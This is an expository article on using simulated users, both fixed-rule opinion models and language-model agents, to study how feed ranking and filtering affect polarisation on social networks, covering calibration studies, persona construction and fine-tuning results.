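# Using simulated users to study how ranking and filtering shape polarisation and public debate on social networks

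## Feeds, polarisation and the reasons for simulating users

In studies with simulated users, researchers write programs that stand in for people, place them on a small artificial social network, let them read and write posts, and change the rule that determines which posts each of them sees. They want to know whether that rule, rather than the people or the news of the day, drives users apart or spoils their discussions. The general method is decades old, as Törnberg, Valeeva and colleagues (2023) note in *Simulating Social Media Using Large Language Models*, but earlier simulated users followed a few simple rules and could not talk, whereas those built on language models can write fluent text.

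### The feed as a loop

A feed is the ordered list of posts that a platform shows a user. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, followed a post through the code that X has published. The platform first gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, both from accounts the user follows and from accounts they don't. Machine-learning models score each candidate by predicting how the user will react to it. Filters before and after scoring remove posts that are too old, already seen or flagged as unsafe, and a last step adds advertisements. Facebook works in much the same way for posts from friends, pages and groups. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a light model picks about 500 posts, and the system then ranks them by a relevance score.

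The score on X is a weighted sum, which Li and Gao (2026) write as S = Σ wₖpₖ in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* The term pₖ is the predicted probability of one kind of reaction, and wₖ is the weight the company gives it. The company sets the weights by judging what each reaction is worth, and can change them at any time. In the 2023 version, a reply counted 13.5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5. In the weights X published in August 2026, a reply counts only 5.

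Such a change can reorder posts even when their content stays the same. Suppose the models give one post a 2% chance of a reply, 1% of a repost and 10% of a like, and give another post 0.5%, 5% and 30%. Under the 2023 weights, the first post scores 0.33 and the second 0.27, so the first ranks higher. With the reply weight at 5 and the other two unchanged, the scores are 0.16 and 0.23, so the second ranks higher.

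Users' reactions then go back into the calculation. The inputs Meta lists include how a user has interacted with the author before, how many friends liked the post and how many comments it has. Replying to a provocative post, even to object, makes the platform more likely to show the user that author again.

Reactions to posts can also influence what people write next. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, an analysis of 2.7 million observations from Facebook and Twitter (now X), found that posts about the political out-group were more likely to be shared than posts about the author's own side. Politicians who watch share counts can learn from this to post more about their opponents. There is also experimental evidence that what people read affects what they write. In one experiment, 742 users of Facebook, X and YouTube installed a browser extension that hid toxic posts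 and comments at random for six weeks, as one of the experimenters explains in ProMarket's *How toxic content drives user engagement on social media* (2025). Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues report in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* that people who saw less toxic material also wrote less of it.

The loop has four steps: users post, the platform ranks and filters the posts, users react, and their reactions change both the next ranking and the next posts.

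### Three things called polarisation

*Opinion polarisation* is how far apart the opinions in a population are. Suppose most people in a village once had mild views about a planned wind farm, but now half strongly support it and half want it stopped. Their opinions have polarised, even if the two groups are still friendly with each other.

*Affective polarisation* is the gap between people's warmth towards their own political side and towards the other. Two brothers-in-law may want nearly the same taxes and schools and still dislike each other because they vote for rival parties. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, stress that the measure only makes sense as a contrast between groups. A voter who is equally cold towards every party, for example, shows no gap.

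*Segregation* is the division of a network into communities with few ties or exchanges between them. For example, accountants and warehouse staff may eat at separate tables in a company canteen for years. They need not disagree or dislike each other, but what is said at one table does not reach the other.

Törnberg and colleagues point to studies in which contact with opposing views made people more hostile instead of more reflective. A ranking rule that shows people more posts from the other party could therefore reduce segregation while increasing affective polarisation. Claiming that a rule "reduces polarisation" is close to useless without specifying which kind.

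### What observation and small experiments miss

Researchers cannot observe the same society in the same year under two different ranking rules. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe the usual workaround, which is to compare groups that differ by accident, such as colleges that got Facebook at different dates. The comparison is valid only if the accident did not coincide with other differences that affect the outcome. Such accidents are rare for ranking rules because a platform often applies a new rule to all its users, in a year when elections and scandals may also affect public debate.

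A log of which posts spread also reflects the ranking and filtering under study, so researchers cannot use it to separate what people wanted to pass on from what the platform showed them. Li and Gao treat this as the main weakness of the observational work on misinformation. Reading the platform's code helps only partly. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where X's running code depends on a model, service, list or setting that the company did not release, and the parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect.

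In a randomised experiment, the platform applies the new rule to randomly chosen users and compares them with the rest. This method works well for testing a headache pill, but users of a social network affect what one another read. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give the example of a person switched to a chronological feed, which still fills up with things that friends found through the old ranking and passed on. The new rule can also affect users outside the treated group. *Testing for arbitrary interference on experimentation platforms* (2017), a study done with LinkedIn, notes that a user with a better-ranked feed likes and shares more, which alters the feeds of that user's connections. The treated group therefore gets a diluted treatment, and the comparison group gets some of it by accident. Both usually shrink the measured difference, so the rule's effect may be larger than a result near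 zero suggests.

An ordinary trial of a new feed rule can miss the rule's effect on users' contacts. *Using Ego-Clusters to Measure Network Effects at LinkedIn* (2019) describes a trial in which people under a new feed rule were 5% less engaged, though they commented, liked and reshared 16% more. The researchers then took about 80,000 members whose own feed rule stayed the same, and gave the new rule to the contacts of half of them. Engagement was 3.1% higher in that half than in the other (p = 0.03), a gain the ordinary trial had missed. A much larger case comes from Facebook, which in one US election let users announce that they had voted and see how many others had. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite a count of 60,000 extra votes from the direct effect and a further 280,000 through friends.

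What people write is the harder part. When a few hundred scattered users get a calmer feed, their calmer posts drop into a network of millions who still write for the old rule. If everyone got the calmer feed, anyone looking for an audience would have different posts to imitate and different reactions to chase, and every reader would see the result. No trial on scattered individuals contains that situation. Experimenters can assign whole clusters of connected people together, and platforms do so when they test products, but this takes far more people and usually the company's help. (Experiments on real users remain the main check on simulations, and a later section compares the two.)

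In a simulation, researchers can run the entire network twice with the same users, news and starting ties, applying the old rule to every user in one run and the new rule in the other. No real person is exposed to a harmful version, and the method is cheap. Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, point to the cost of recruiting participants and platforms' growing restrictions on access, and propose using simulation to screen ideas before researchers test them on people.

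Li and colleagues, however, filled the feeds of their 13,835 simulated users from a pool of 467,312 recorded posts rather than from what those users wrote. This design suits finding out which placement of a news item draws the most reactions, but it cannot show what happens once everyone's writing changes. In the simulation by Törnberg and colleagues, each simulated user's likes and comments affect what the next one sees. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) lists later simulations in which the ties between users also change as they interact.

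A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word, and it can write whole passages by doing this repeatedly. To simulate a user, researchers give the model a persona (a description of the person to imitate) and the posts in that person's feed, then ask what the person would write, like or ignore.

Simulated users may not behave like the people they represent. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a researcher's guide, warns that simulated users built on models with the usual safety and helpfulness training often drift towards consensus, which is a problem when studying conflict. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) state their view in the title of their review, *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*.

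### A formal model of the loop

*Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks* (Münker, Schwager and Rettinger, 2026) sets out a general five-part model of a simulated network, partly because European law obliges large platforms to assess their effects on public debate.

- The state **a** is everything a user has sent and received on the network so far.
- The update **u** turns the old state and the latest messages into a new state.
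- The behaviour **b** turns a state into the messages the user sends next.
- The network rule **r** takes all the messages on their way to a user and returns the list that the user actually gets.
- The discourse measure **q** turns the messages of later rounds into a single number, such as the degree of outrage or hate speech.

Each user has their own a, u, b and r, so the ranking can be personalised. Messages include likes, shares, images and videos as well as text, as Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2025) specify in an earlier version of the same paper. Besides ranking and filtering, the rule r can attach a warning to a post or insert an advertisement.

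With M for messages, t for the current round and a tilde for the list after the platform has worked on it, one round for one user looks like this:

M̃ₜ = r(Mₜ)

aₜ₊₁ = u(aₜ, M̃ₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = b(aₜ₊₁)

After n rounds the researcher computes q(Mₜ₊₁, …, Mₜ₊ₙ).

Suppose two users, Ana and Ben, live in the same town. Ana's state a holds months of exchanges about traffic, and from it her behaviour b produces a post saying that the new cycle lane is a waste of money. Ben's network rule r takes this post and five others, drops one of the six as spam, and orders the rest by predicted reactions. Ana's post comes first because it looks likely to draw replies. Ben's update u adds this feed to his state a. From the new state, his behaviour b produces a reply telling Ana that people like her do not care whether children get run over.

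Ana receives that reply along with a friendly comment from a neighbour. Her r puts Ben's reply first. Her u updates her state with both messages, and her b produces a second post, this time about cyclists in general and ruder than the first. Let q be the share of hostile messages among those that followed the original post. Two of the three, Ben's reply and Ana's second post, are hostile, so q is 0.67.

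Now run the round again with a different r, one that shows Ben only three posts, none of them Ana's. Ben has nothing to answer. Ana gets the neighbour's comment and replies politely, and q is 0. The people and the opening post were the same in both runs, so the difference in q is the effect of r. (With a language model some of it may be luck, because the same persona can write different things on different occasions. Researchers therefore need to repeat their runs.)

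Of the three kinds of polarisation, segregation is the easiest to turn into a q, because the researcher can count who answers whom. Opinions and warmth are harder because the model has no separate variable for either, so the researcher must either infer them from what the simulated users write or ask those users directly. The state also leaves out everything that happens away from the platform, where most people get a good part of their politics.

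In this model r affects opinions only through u and b. If those are wrong, the measured effect can be wrong even when the researcher has copied the platform's ranking exactly. Münker and colleagues therefore want every q published with two error scores. One compares the simulated messages with real users' messages, and the other compares the simulated feeds with the feeds real users received. Low errors mean high empirical realism, a close match with recorded behaviour. Their own tests cover only b, for very active users in political discussions on X, and only in one-turn interactions, which end after a single post or reply.

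## Choosing between fixed rules and language models

A researcher can implement the update u and the behaviour b of the formal model with either a fixed rule, which is a formula that turns numbers into other numbers, or a language model. This choice affects how much the study costs, how many users it includes and how easily anyone can trace the cause of a result. It also determines whether the wording of a post can affect the results.

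A fixed rule needs only a few additions and multiplications per user per round, so researchers can run a simulation thousands of times and try hundreds of settings. Readers can check a round by hand. The drawback is that the model represents each post only as a number. If −0.8 stands for strong opposition to a wind farm, a courteous objection and a stream of insults may both enter the model as −0.8. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes the classical models as transparent but without any notion of language. Someone studying whether a ranking rule makes people ruder would have to add rudeness as a second number and decide how it affects readers, which comes close to assuming the answer. According to *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026), researchers also have to redesign fixed rules extensively for each new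 population or intervention.

### Three rules for changing an opinion

Most fixed-rule studies of opinion build on one of three models. Hegselmann and Krause set out all three in a common notation in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation* (2002). Here, xᵢ(t) is the opinion of user i in round t.

In the DeGroot model, which dates from 1974, each user repeatedly takes a weighted average of everyone's opinions:

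xᵢ(t+1) = aᵢ₁x₁(t) + aᵢ₂x₂(t) + … + aᵢₙxₙ(t)

The weight aᵢⱼ is the influence of user j on user i. No weight is negative, and each user's weights add up to 1. If every user gives at least some weight to every other, the whole group ends with the same opinion, however far apart its members began. Under this condition, the model cannot produce lasting polarisation. In 1964 the psychologist Robert Abelson, quoted by Hegselmann and Krause, asked "what on earth one must assume" to get a divided community from such models.

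Friedkin and Johnsen's answer was stubbornness. In their model each user has an attachment gᵢ, between 0 and 1, to his or her first opinion:

xᵢ(t+1) = gᵢxᵢ(0) + (1 − gᵢ)[aᵢ₁x₁(t) + … + aᵢₙxₙ(t)]

When g is 0, this is the DeGroot model, and when g is 1, the user's opinion never changes. Suppose four users have opinions of −0.8, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.8 and weigh all four opinions equally. Under DeGroot, they all reach 0 after one round. If g is 0.5 for each user, they move to −0.4, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, which halves the distances between them, and stay there.

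Under bounded confidence, people are influenced only by opinions fairly close to their own. Deffuant, Neau and colleagues, in *Mixing beliefs among interacting agents*, let two randomly chosen users meet at each step. If their opinions x and x′ differ by less than a threshold d, both change:

x becomes x + μ(x′ − x)

x′ becomes x′ + μ(x − x′)

The number μ sets how far the two people move. At its maximum of 0.5, both land on the midpoint. If they differ by more than d, neither moves, because such people "do not even bother to discuss", whether from lack of understanding, conflicting interests or social pressure.

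Hegselmann and Krause have everyone update at once instead. Each user moves to the plain average of all opinions within a threshold ε, including his or her own:

xᵢ(t+1) = the average of all xⱼ(t) for which |xᵢ(t) − xⱼ(t)| ≤ ε

### Four users and one threshold

The same arithmetic can describe a platform that filters by opinion. Suppose the four users have a feed that hides every opinion more than 0.5 away from the reader's own. The users at −0.8 and 0.8 see nobody, since the nearest opinion to each is 0.6 away. The two in the middle see each other and meet at 0. Neighbouring opinions are then 0.8 apart, so nobody sees a different opinion and the three groups remain permanently.

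Now let the feed hide only opinions more than 0.7 away. The outer users can see their nearest neighbours, and all four converge:

| Round | User A | User B | User C | User D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.80 | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 1 | −0.50 | −0.27 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 2 | −0.38 | −0.17 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| 3 | −0.13 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The outcome changes at a threshold of 0.6, the widest gap between neighbouring opinions at the start. Hegselmann and Krause report that groups of up to four users reach agreement exactly when no such gap exceeds the threshold, though this is not guaranteed with five. A threshold of 0.59 therefore produces a lasting split and one of 0.61 produces agreement, although few people would consider the two values different assumptions about human beings.

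Large populations are just as sensitive to the threshold. Hegselmann and Krause started 625 users at random points on a scale from 0 to 1. The users ended with 38 separate opinions at a threshold of 0.01, split into two camps at 0.15, and all agreed at 0.25. The two camps form because users at the extremes have neighbours on only one side, so they drift inwards and bunch together. These bunches draw in users from the middle until too few remain there to connect the two groups.

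In *Interacting Agents and Continuous Opinions Dynamics*, Weisbuch, Deffuant and colleagues give the rule of thumb that users who interact in random pairs form about 1/(2d) camps, rounded down, where d is the threshold. A threshold of 0.2 thus gives two camps. But when they gave 8 of 200 users a threshold of 0.4 and left the rest at 0.2, those eight slowly drew the two camps together into one. A researcher therefore needs to know how the threshold varies between people as well as its average.

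Ranking and filtering are also hard to study because a post has no influence if the feed hides it or the reader dismisses it. The smaller of the feed's and the reader's thresholds therefore determines which posts can have an influence. If the four users ignore any opinion more than 0.5 away from their own, relaxing the feed's limit from 0.5 to 0.7 changes nothing. Researchers cannot predict the feed's effect without measuring the users' thresholds.

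The parameters of fixed rules are hard to measure because platforms mostly record approval. *Likelihood-Based Methods Improve Parameter Estimation in Opinion Dynamics Models* (2023) notes that a retweet signals support, while data on users who read a post and disagreed are much harder to get. The statistics are less of an obstacle. In *Bias and Identifiability in the Bounded Confidence Model* (2025), the average error in estimating the threshold was only about 0.001 even with ten users. However, the researchers took μ as known, and their users were simulated to follow the bounded-confidence rule, while real people may follow some other rule.

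### What fixed-rule models found about recommendation

The writer Eli Pariser coined the term "filter bubble" for personalised information that favours what a user already likes. Gottron and Schwagereit (2016), in *The Impact of the Filter Bubble*, tried to measure how strong such a bubble becomes, using 10,000 simulated users with interests spread over 100 invented topics. In each round, users wrote ten-word messages to their friends. Each user's filter kept the 20 incoming messages it rated most relevant, the user marked some of them as relevant, and the filter learned from the marks.

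After 100 rounds, up to 73% of the messages an average user saw fell within their core interests, compared with 5–20% of the messages of a randomly chosen stranger. For the best-connected users the figure was 87%, because their filters had more messages to choose from. A filter that learned about authors instead of words narrowed topics slightly less (the figure for the best-connected users was 80%) but sharply reduced the number of friends a user heard from.

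Gottron and Schwagereit had no data on how often people mark a message as relevant inside or outside their core interests, so they ran all 441 combinations of the two probabilities in steps of 0.05. The effect appeared wherever users favoured their core interests, which makes its direction fairly convincing. The 73% is the top of a range, not an estimate for any real network.

Their simulated users had interests but no opinions, and their ties never changed. In *How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks*, Veider, Jäger and Tang (2026) let both opinions and ties change, using an adaptive voter model. Its 100 users start evenly split between two opinions. At each step, a randomly chosen user either copies the opinion of a random neighbour or moves one tie to someone who shares their opinion. Under free rewiring, the new contact can be anyone in the network who agrees. Under local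 rewiring, the new contact must also be a friend of a friend, as in the "people you may know" suggestions on Facebook or LinkedIn.

Across 500 runs per setting, frequent free rewiring typically split the network into two camps of nearly equal size. Local rewiring split it into many small, like-minded groups and left many users with no ties. In a network that began with tight clusters of friends, the most common group size was about 8% of the population, or eight people. Friend-of-a-friend suggestions cannot reconnect a group that has lost its last outside tie, but free rewiring can. Local rewiring still produced more of these small groups than free rewiring did when some new ties were allowed to go to people who disagreed.

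It also left the two opinions more evenly balanced at the end, which Veider and colleagues count as greater polarisation. The result is better evidence about segregation than about opinions moving further apart, because users can hold only one of two opinions.

*Segregation Before Polarization* (Zhao, Sasahara and Chen, 2026) distinguishes segregation from polarisation. It simulates 500 users who hold opinions between −1 and 1 and see posts from about 15 accounts they follow, plus up to ten recommended posts. Each user's opinion moves towards the average of the posts within 0.45 of it. Occasionally, users unfollow an account whose post is outside that range and follow the author of a recommended post within it. The paper compares content-based recommendation, which picks posts closest to the user's opinion, with link-based recommendation, which picks posts by people who share the user's contacts.

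When users changed their opinions and their ties at similar rates, content-based recommendation tended to segregate the network first and polarise opinions later. A platform that monitored only opinion polarisation would therefore detect the segregation late. Without reposting, these networks almost always ended in agreement, but with it a substantial share ended in separate camps. Part of the reason may be that a friend with similar views can repost something too far from the reader's own views for the reader to tolerate, and the reader then drops the friend. Reposting raised the number of such changes of ties by 34%.

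All 1,024 settings in that comparison use the same threshold, 0.45. Given how much a small change affected the four users, the results may not hold at other thresholds. Zhao and colleagues call validation against real data a critical next step. Veider and colleagues did not calibrate their model to data either. Both studies show that a recommendation rule could divide a network in this way, but they do not provide evidence that one has.

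### Taking the numbers from people

In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) estimated the numbers for their simulated users from real people's clicks, then tested the simulation on people again. This addresses a common criticism of fixed rules, that researchers can pick whatever numbers give an interesting result.

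The model contains a ranked list of ten news articles about one event, two for each of five political stances from −2 (extreme left) to 2 (extreme right). Users arrive one at a time. Each clicks on one article and may then highlight it, meaning like or share it. The probability that a user of stance sᵤ clicks on article n is

P(n) = β^(N − rₙ) · C(sₙ, sᵤ) / Σₘ β^(N − rₘ) · C(sₘ, sᵤ)

Here N is the number of articles, rₙ is the position of article n, sₙ is its stance, and the sum runs over all the articles in the list. An article gets β times as much attention as the one directly below it. C is the tendency of users with one stance to click on articles with another.

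The ranking rule orders articles by popularity points. A plain click adds 1 point to an article and a highlighted click adds 1 + η. Left, centre and right users have separate lists. A click counts in full on the list for the user's own group and is multiplied by (1 − λ) on the other two. When λ is 0, everyone gets the same ranking, and when λ is 1, each group's ranking depends only on its own members' clicks.

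The behavioural estimates come from an experiment in which 432 US residents saw randomly ordered lists of articles on gender policies, vaccination, immigration and climate change. The estimated β was 1.09, so the top article gets slightly more than twice the attention of the tenth. Centre users clicked on articles of their own stance about twice as often as chance would predict, and users at the extremes about one and a half times as often. After clicking, about 50% of extreme-left users and 47% of extreme-right users highlighted the article, compared with 30–40% of everyone else. If η is 100, an average click from an extreme-left user is worth 51 points, and one from a user nearer the centre is worth 31 to 41.

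The researchers then simulated 250 users, 1,000 times per setting, and recorded two outcomes. Audience extremism is the average distance of the clicked articles from the centre. Audience polarisation is the average stance of the articles right-leaning users click on, minus the same average for left-leaning users. Both rose steadily as η and λ rose, and personalisation (λ) had the stronger effect. Both outcomes measure what users read, and users' opinions never change in this model, so the results are not direct evidence about opinion or affective polarisation.

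In a second experiment, 1,534 people clicked on lists that changed with earlier participants' clicks. The experiment compared a neutral rule (η and λ both 0) with a personalised one that strongly rewarded highlighting (η = 100, λ = 1). Each combination of rule and topic had three separate lists, 24 in all, with about 253 interactions on each.

Under the neutral rule, centrist articles ranked highest, with an average position of 2.4. Under the other rule, extreme-right articles climbed from an average position of 7.7 to 3.2 on the lists of right-leaning users, and extreme-left articles from 6.0 to 4.1 on those of left-leaning users. Clicks on extreme articles from the reader's own side rose by about 20% in both groups, while clicks on centrist articles fell by 15–20%. Centre users showed no significant change. Audience extremism rose on all four topics, though not significantly on climate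 change, and audience polarisation rose on all but gender policies.

Across the eight combinations of topic and rule, the correlation between simulation and experiment was 0.88 for both outcomes (p = 0.004). The simulation also correctly predicted that extremism would rise most on vaccination. But eight points are few, and some of the agreement arises because both outcomes tend to be higher under the second rule. Three lists per combination are too few for a significance test that treats each list as one observation, so the reported tests use individual clicks or blocks of 10 to 50 clicks. The experiment also changed η and λ together, so only the simulation provides evidence of their separate effects.

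Fitting the rules to data partly answers the objection that they are arbitrary. D'Ignazi and colleagues estimated the figure of 1.09 from people who saw lists in random order, before there was any feedback loop to tune, rather than choosing it to make the lists drift apart. The figure also has a known margin of error, and the second experiment was a test the model could have failed.

The researchers made other choices themselves, including setting η = 100 and λ = 1, values they did not take from any platform. They also assumed an exponential formula for attention, though a power law led to the same conclusions. The click tendencies stay constant, so even after seeing many extreme articles, a simulated population would click as it did at the start. The participants had to click on exactly one labelled headline in what looked like a page of search results. The second experiment tests whether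 the researchers understood the feedback loop on their own small platform, and people may behave differently on Facebook.

### What a language model adds, and what it costs

None of these rule-based simulated users can write a post. Researchers need text to study insults, persuasion or the quality of an argument, and there is evidence that language-model users react to tone. Language-model users are also easier to adapt to a new setting, because the researcher can write a new persona instead of a new formula. Li and colleagues cite a study in which language models given personal characteristics replicated 76% of experimental findings in marketing research, but they also cite the judgement that such simulated users are still "recognizably unhuman" at best.

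Simulating users with language models takes far more computation than using fixed rules. *Integrating LLM and Diffusion-Based Agents for Social Simulation* (2025) measures this computation in tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. On one dataset, simulating a single post took about 43 million tokens with a system called AgentSociety and an estimated 301 million with another, YuLan-OneSim. A hybrid needed 5.5 million, because a language model simulated only selected users and a statistical model that takes less computation extended the result to the rest.

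Simulations with language models can still include large populations. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the growth from 25 language-model users in an early simulation to more than 10,000 in AgentSociety and up to a million in OASIS, a simulator of X and Reddit. Simulating this many users requires more computing power, a longer running time or less accurate users. *From Tokens To Agents* likewise notes that larger models may perform better, but that simulating a whole platform with them becomes extremely expensive. These demands also limit how often researchers can repeat a simulation. D'Ignazi and colleagues were able to run 250,000 simulated visits for every setting they tried.

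Language-model users also lack the transparency of fixed rules. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) explains that their decision rule lies in the model's internal weights, which nobody can read like a formula. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), a review by Larooij and Törnberg, argues that this may worsen the old problems of simulation, since results become harder to interpret and replicate. Veider and colleagues chose a voter model partly for this reason.

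Using a language model does not remove the unmeasured number either. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) let groups of language models exchange messages over several rounds. The groups usually reached agreement, at a speed closely related to the one DeGroot's mathematics predicts for the network. But the opinion they agreed on depended on the subject and the language model's biases, and very little on their starting opinions. In a study of feeds, this could hide a real effect, because all the ranking rules will look alike if the population drifts towards the view the model is biased towards under every rule.

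The drift also differs between language models. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026), simulated users built on DeepSeek V3 followed the DeGroot formula almost perfectly, while those built on Mistral Large fitted it worst. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) cites other comparisons in which language-model populations changed their opinions more abruptly than the Friedkin–Johnsen model predicts and polarised more readily than under bounded confidence. Researchers should try several language models for the same reason they would try several values of ε.

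A fixed rule with measured values is usually the better choice for studying who sees whom, because it is easy to check and takes little computing to repeat. A language model is worth the extra computing when the wording of posts is under study. Even then, it makes sense to run a fixed-rule version as well, because if both give the same result, the wording probably had little effect on it.

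## Building a population of language-model users

Researchers must first decide who the simulated users are and whom they follow. In simulations where users follow fixed rules, a few numbers define each user. With a language model, researchers can write a persona from a real person's survey answers, include examples of a real user's past posts in the prompt (the text they give the model), or fine-tune the model (train it further) on real users' posts.

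### From a survey record to a persona

Törnberg and colleagues took their personas from the 2020 American National Election Study (ANES), a large survey of US voters, and later studies have done the same. Each answer is mechanically converted into a short statement addressed to the model. The table shows an example from *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos, 2026), along with the kind of information behind each line.

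| Information about the respondent | Line in the persona |
|---|---|
| Gender, marital status, income | "You are female. You are married. You are high income." |
| Age, religion | "Age: 32. You are not religious." |
| State, education | "You are from California. Education: Graduate degree." |
| Race, sexual orientation | "You are White. You are heterosexual." |
| Vote in the last election | "You voted for Joe Biden in 2020." |
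| Party and strength of attachment | "You are a strong Democrat." |
| Ratings of 90 or more out of 100 | "You love Democrats, Joe Biden, scientists, and journalists." |
| Ratings of 10 or less out of 100 | "You hate Donald Trump, NRA, and Christian Fundamentalists." |
| Place on the liberal–conservative scale | "You consider yourself slightly liberal." |
| Most important national problems | A line naming health care, government and race relations |
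| Occupation, interests | "Your occupation is Data Analyst", and a liking for wine tasting, art galleries and podcasting |

The love and hate lines come from "feeling thermometers", questions on which respondents rate a group or a politician from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Ratings between 10 and 90 produce no such line, so a rating of 90 for journalists produces a love line but a rating of 89 does not.

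Some lines in a simulated user's profile may not come from survey answers. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) had a language model infer an occupation and detailed hobbies for each respondent. Törnberg and colleagues had a model add a name and personality traits. They also used the survey to decide how often each simulated user was active, and left out the political lines for most respondents, who never discussed politics on social media.

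Interviews are a richer source than surveys. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1000 People* (2024) used a language model to simulate 1,052 people from interviews about their lives. The simulated people reproduced the interviewees' answers to the General Social Survey, a US survey of attitudes, 85% as accurately as the interviewees did when they retook it two weeks later. This is good evidence that simulated people can answer questionnaires like the people they are based on, but it doesn't show that they would argue like them.

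### Past posts and further training

A researcher can also show the model what a user has written instead of describing the user. The prompt contains earlier posts by other people, each with the user's actual reply, followed by a new post for the model to answer. The model has to infer the user's views and manner from these examples, so the researcher doesn't have to choose labels such as "strong Democrat".

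Prompting leaves the model itself unchanged, whereas fine-tuning adjusts the model's internal numbers until it assigns a higher probability to what real users wrote. Münker and colleagues used LoRA, a low-compute method that adds a small set of trainable numbers and leaves the original ones unchanged.

Both methods need records of real people, and a later section discusses consent and privacy. *BluePrint* (2025) is a dataset in which each persona represents a cluster of similar users instead of one identifiable person. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026) extends the clustering to posts that users liked or reposted, so it includes people who never write anything. In its tests, fine-tuning on such data improved average scores on SimBench, a benchmark of how well models simulate human behaviour, but did not help a model that was already strong.

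### Imitating users of X

Münker and colleagues compared prompting with fine-tuning on political posts from the first half of 2023. Their English data had 930,000 posts by national politicians and 17.8 million replies by ordinary users, and their German data had 155,000 posts and 185,000 replies. They dropped reposts, texts with links and texts under 32 characters. They then kept only the most active users, because the model needs several examples from each person.

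The model was Llama-3.2-3B, which has about 3 billion parameters and is very small by current standards. In the posting task, it received a politician's name and party, along with a topic, and wrote the post. In the replying task, it received a user's past replies and a new post to answer. A separate program predicted whether a user would reply to a post.

To score the texts, the researchers used BLEU, a measure of overlapping wording that comes from machine translation. In its usual form,

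BLEU = B · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of single words in the generated text that also occur in the real one, and p₂, p₃ and p₄ are the same share for sequences of two, three and four consecutive words. B lowers the score if the generated text is shorter than the real one, and is otherwise 1. A score of 1 means identical wording.

Suppose a real user wrote "The new cycle lane is a waste of money". If the model writes "The new cycle lane is a great use of money", it matches 8 of 10 words, 6 of 9 pairs, 4 of 8 triples and 3 of 7 four-word sequences, and scores 0.58. If it writes "Pure squandering of taxpayers' cash", it matches only the word "of" and scores 0, although Münker and colleagues used a smoothed version that avoids exact zeros. A reply that reverses the user's opinion can therefore score higher than one that rephrases it. A low score also doesn't prove that a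 reply was out of character, since a person could have answered the same post in many ways.

Münker and colleagues therefore also compared embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Closer embeddings indicate more similar texts.

| Task | BLEU, prompted | BLEU, fine-tuned | Distance, prompted | Distance, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English posts | 0.015 | 0.085 | 2.018 | 1.461 |
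| English replies | 0.019 | 0.239 | 2.006 | 1.427 |
| German posts | 0.009 | 0.025 | 2.530 | 1.499 |
| German replies | 0.005 | 0.021 | 3.855 | 2.891 |

Fine-tuning improved English replies most. Prompted replies were about a third too long, while fine-tuned ones were close to the right length (the paper gives the ratio as 0.916 in one place and 1.003 in another). Tone improved less. The correlation between real and generated replies rose from 0.38 to 0.57 for offensiveness and from 0.17 to 0.38 for irony. Even the fine-tuned model therefore only loosely predicts when a particular user will turn nasty, which is a problem for studying hostility.

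For German replies, the BLEU score of 0.021 had a standard deviation of 0.031, so the gain is barely distinguishable from noise. Münker and colleagues suspect that the model's original training included much less German than English. According to *From Tokens To Agents*, language models also split non-English text into more tokens and process it less reliably. But the German collection of replies was about a hundredth the size of the English one, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of language from that of the amount of data.

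The program that predicted whether a user would reply was right 98% of the time in English and about 70% in German, where guessing would give 50%. These figures depend on Münker and colleagues' assumption that users had decided to ignore every post they didn't reply to, although some of those posts may never have appeared in their feeds. The program may therefore have partly learned which posts X's ranking rule showed people. If so, in a simulation that changes the ranking rule, the simulated users' behaviour would still partly reflect the old one.

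Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*, repeated the reply task with three larger models, each with about 8 billion parameters. They trained on 3,800 users per language and tested on 650 others. In English, their best model's BLEU score rose only from 0.053 to 0.083, far short of the earlier study's 0.239. The data and models differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable. The earlier study also used only the most active users. Its test samples were reportedly kept out of training, but it is unclear whether its test users were.

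The follow-up also compared different ways of giving the model an identity. For each user, a much larger language model wrote a biography from past replies. The researchers then gave Llama 3.1 the biography, up to 29 of the replies themselves, both, or nothing. These are the English results:

| What the model knew about the user | BLEU, prompted | BLEU, fine-tuned | Length against real reply, prompted |
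|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.004 | 0.076 | 4.4 times |
| Biography | 0.005 | 0.079 | 4.9 times |
| Past replies | 0.054 | 0.077 | 1.1 times |
| Both | 0.053 | 0.083 | 1.1 times |

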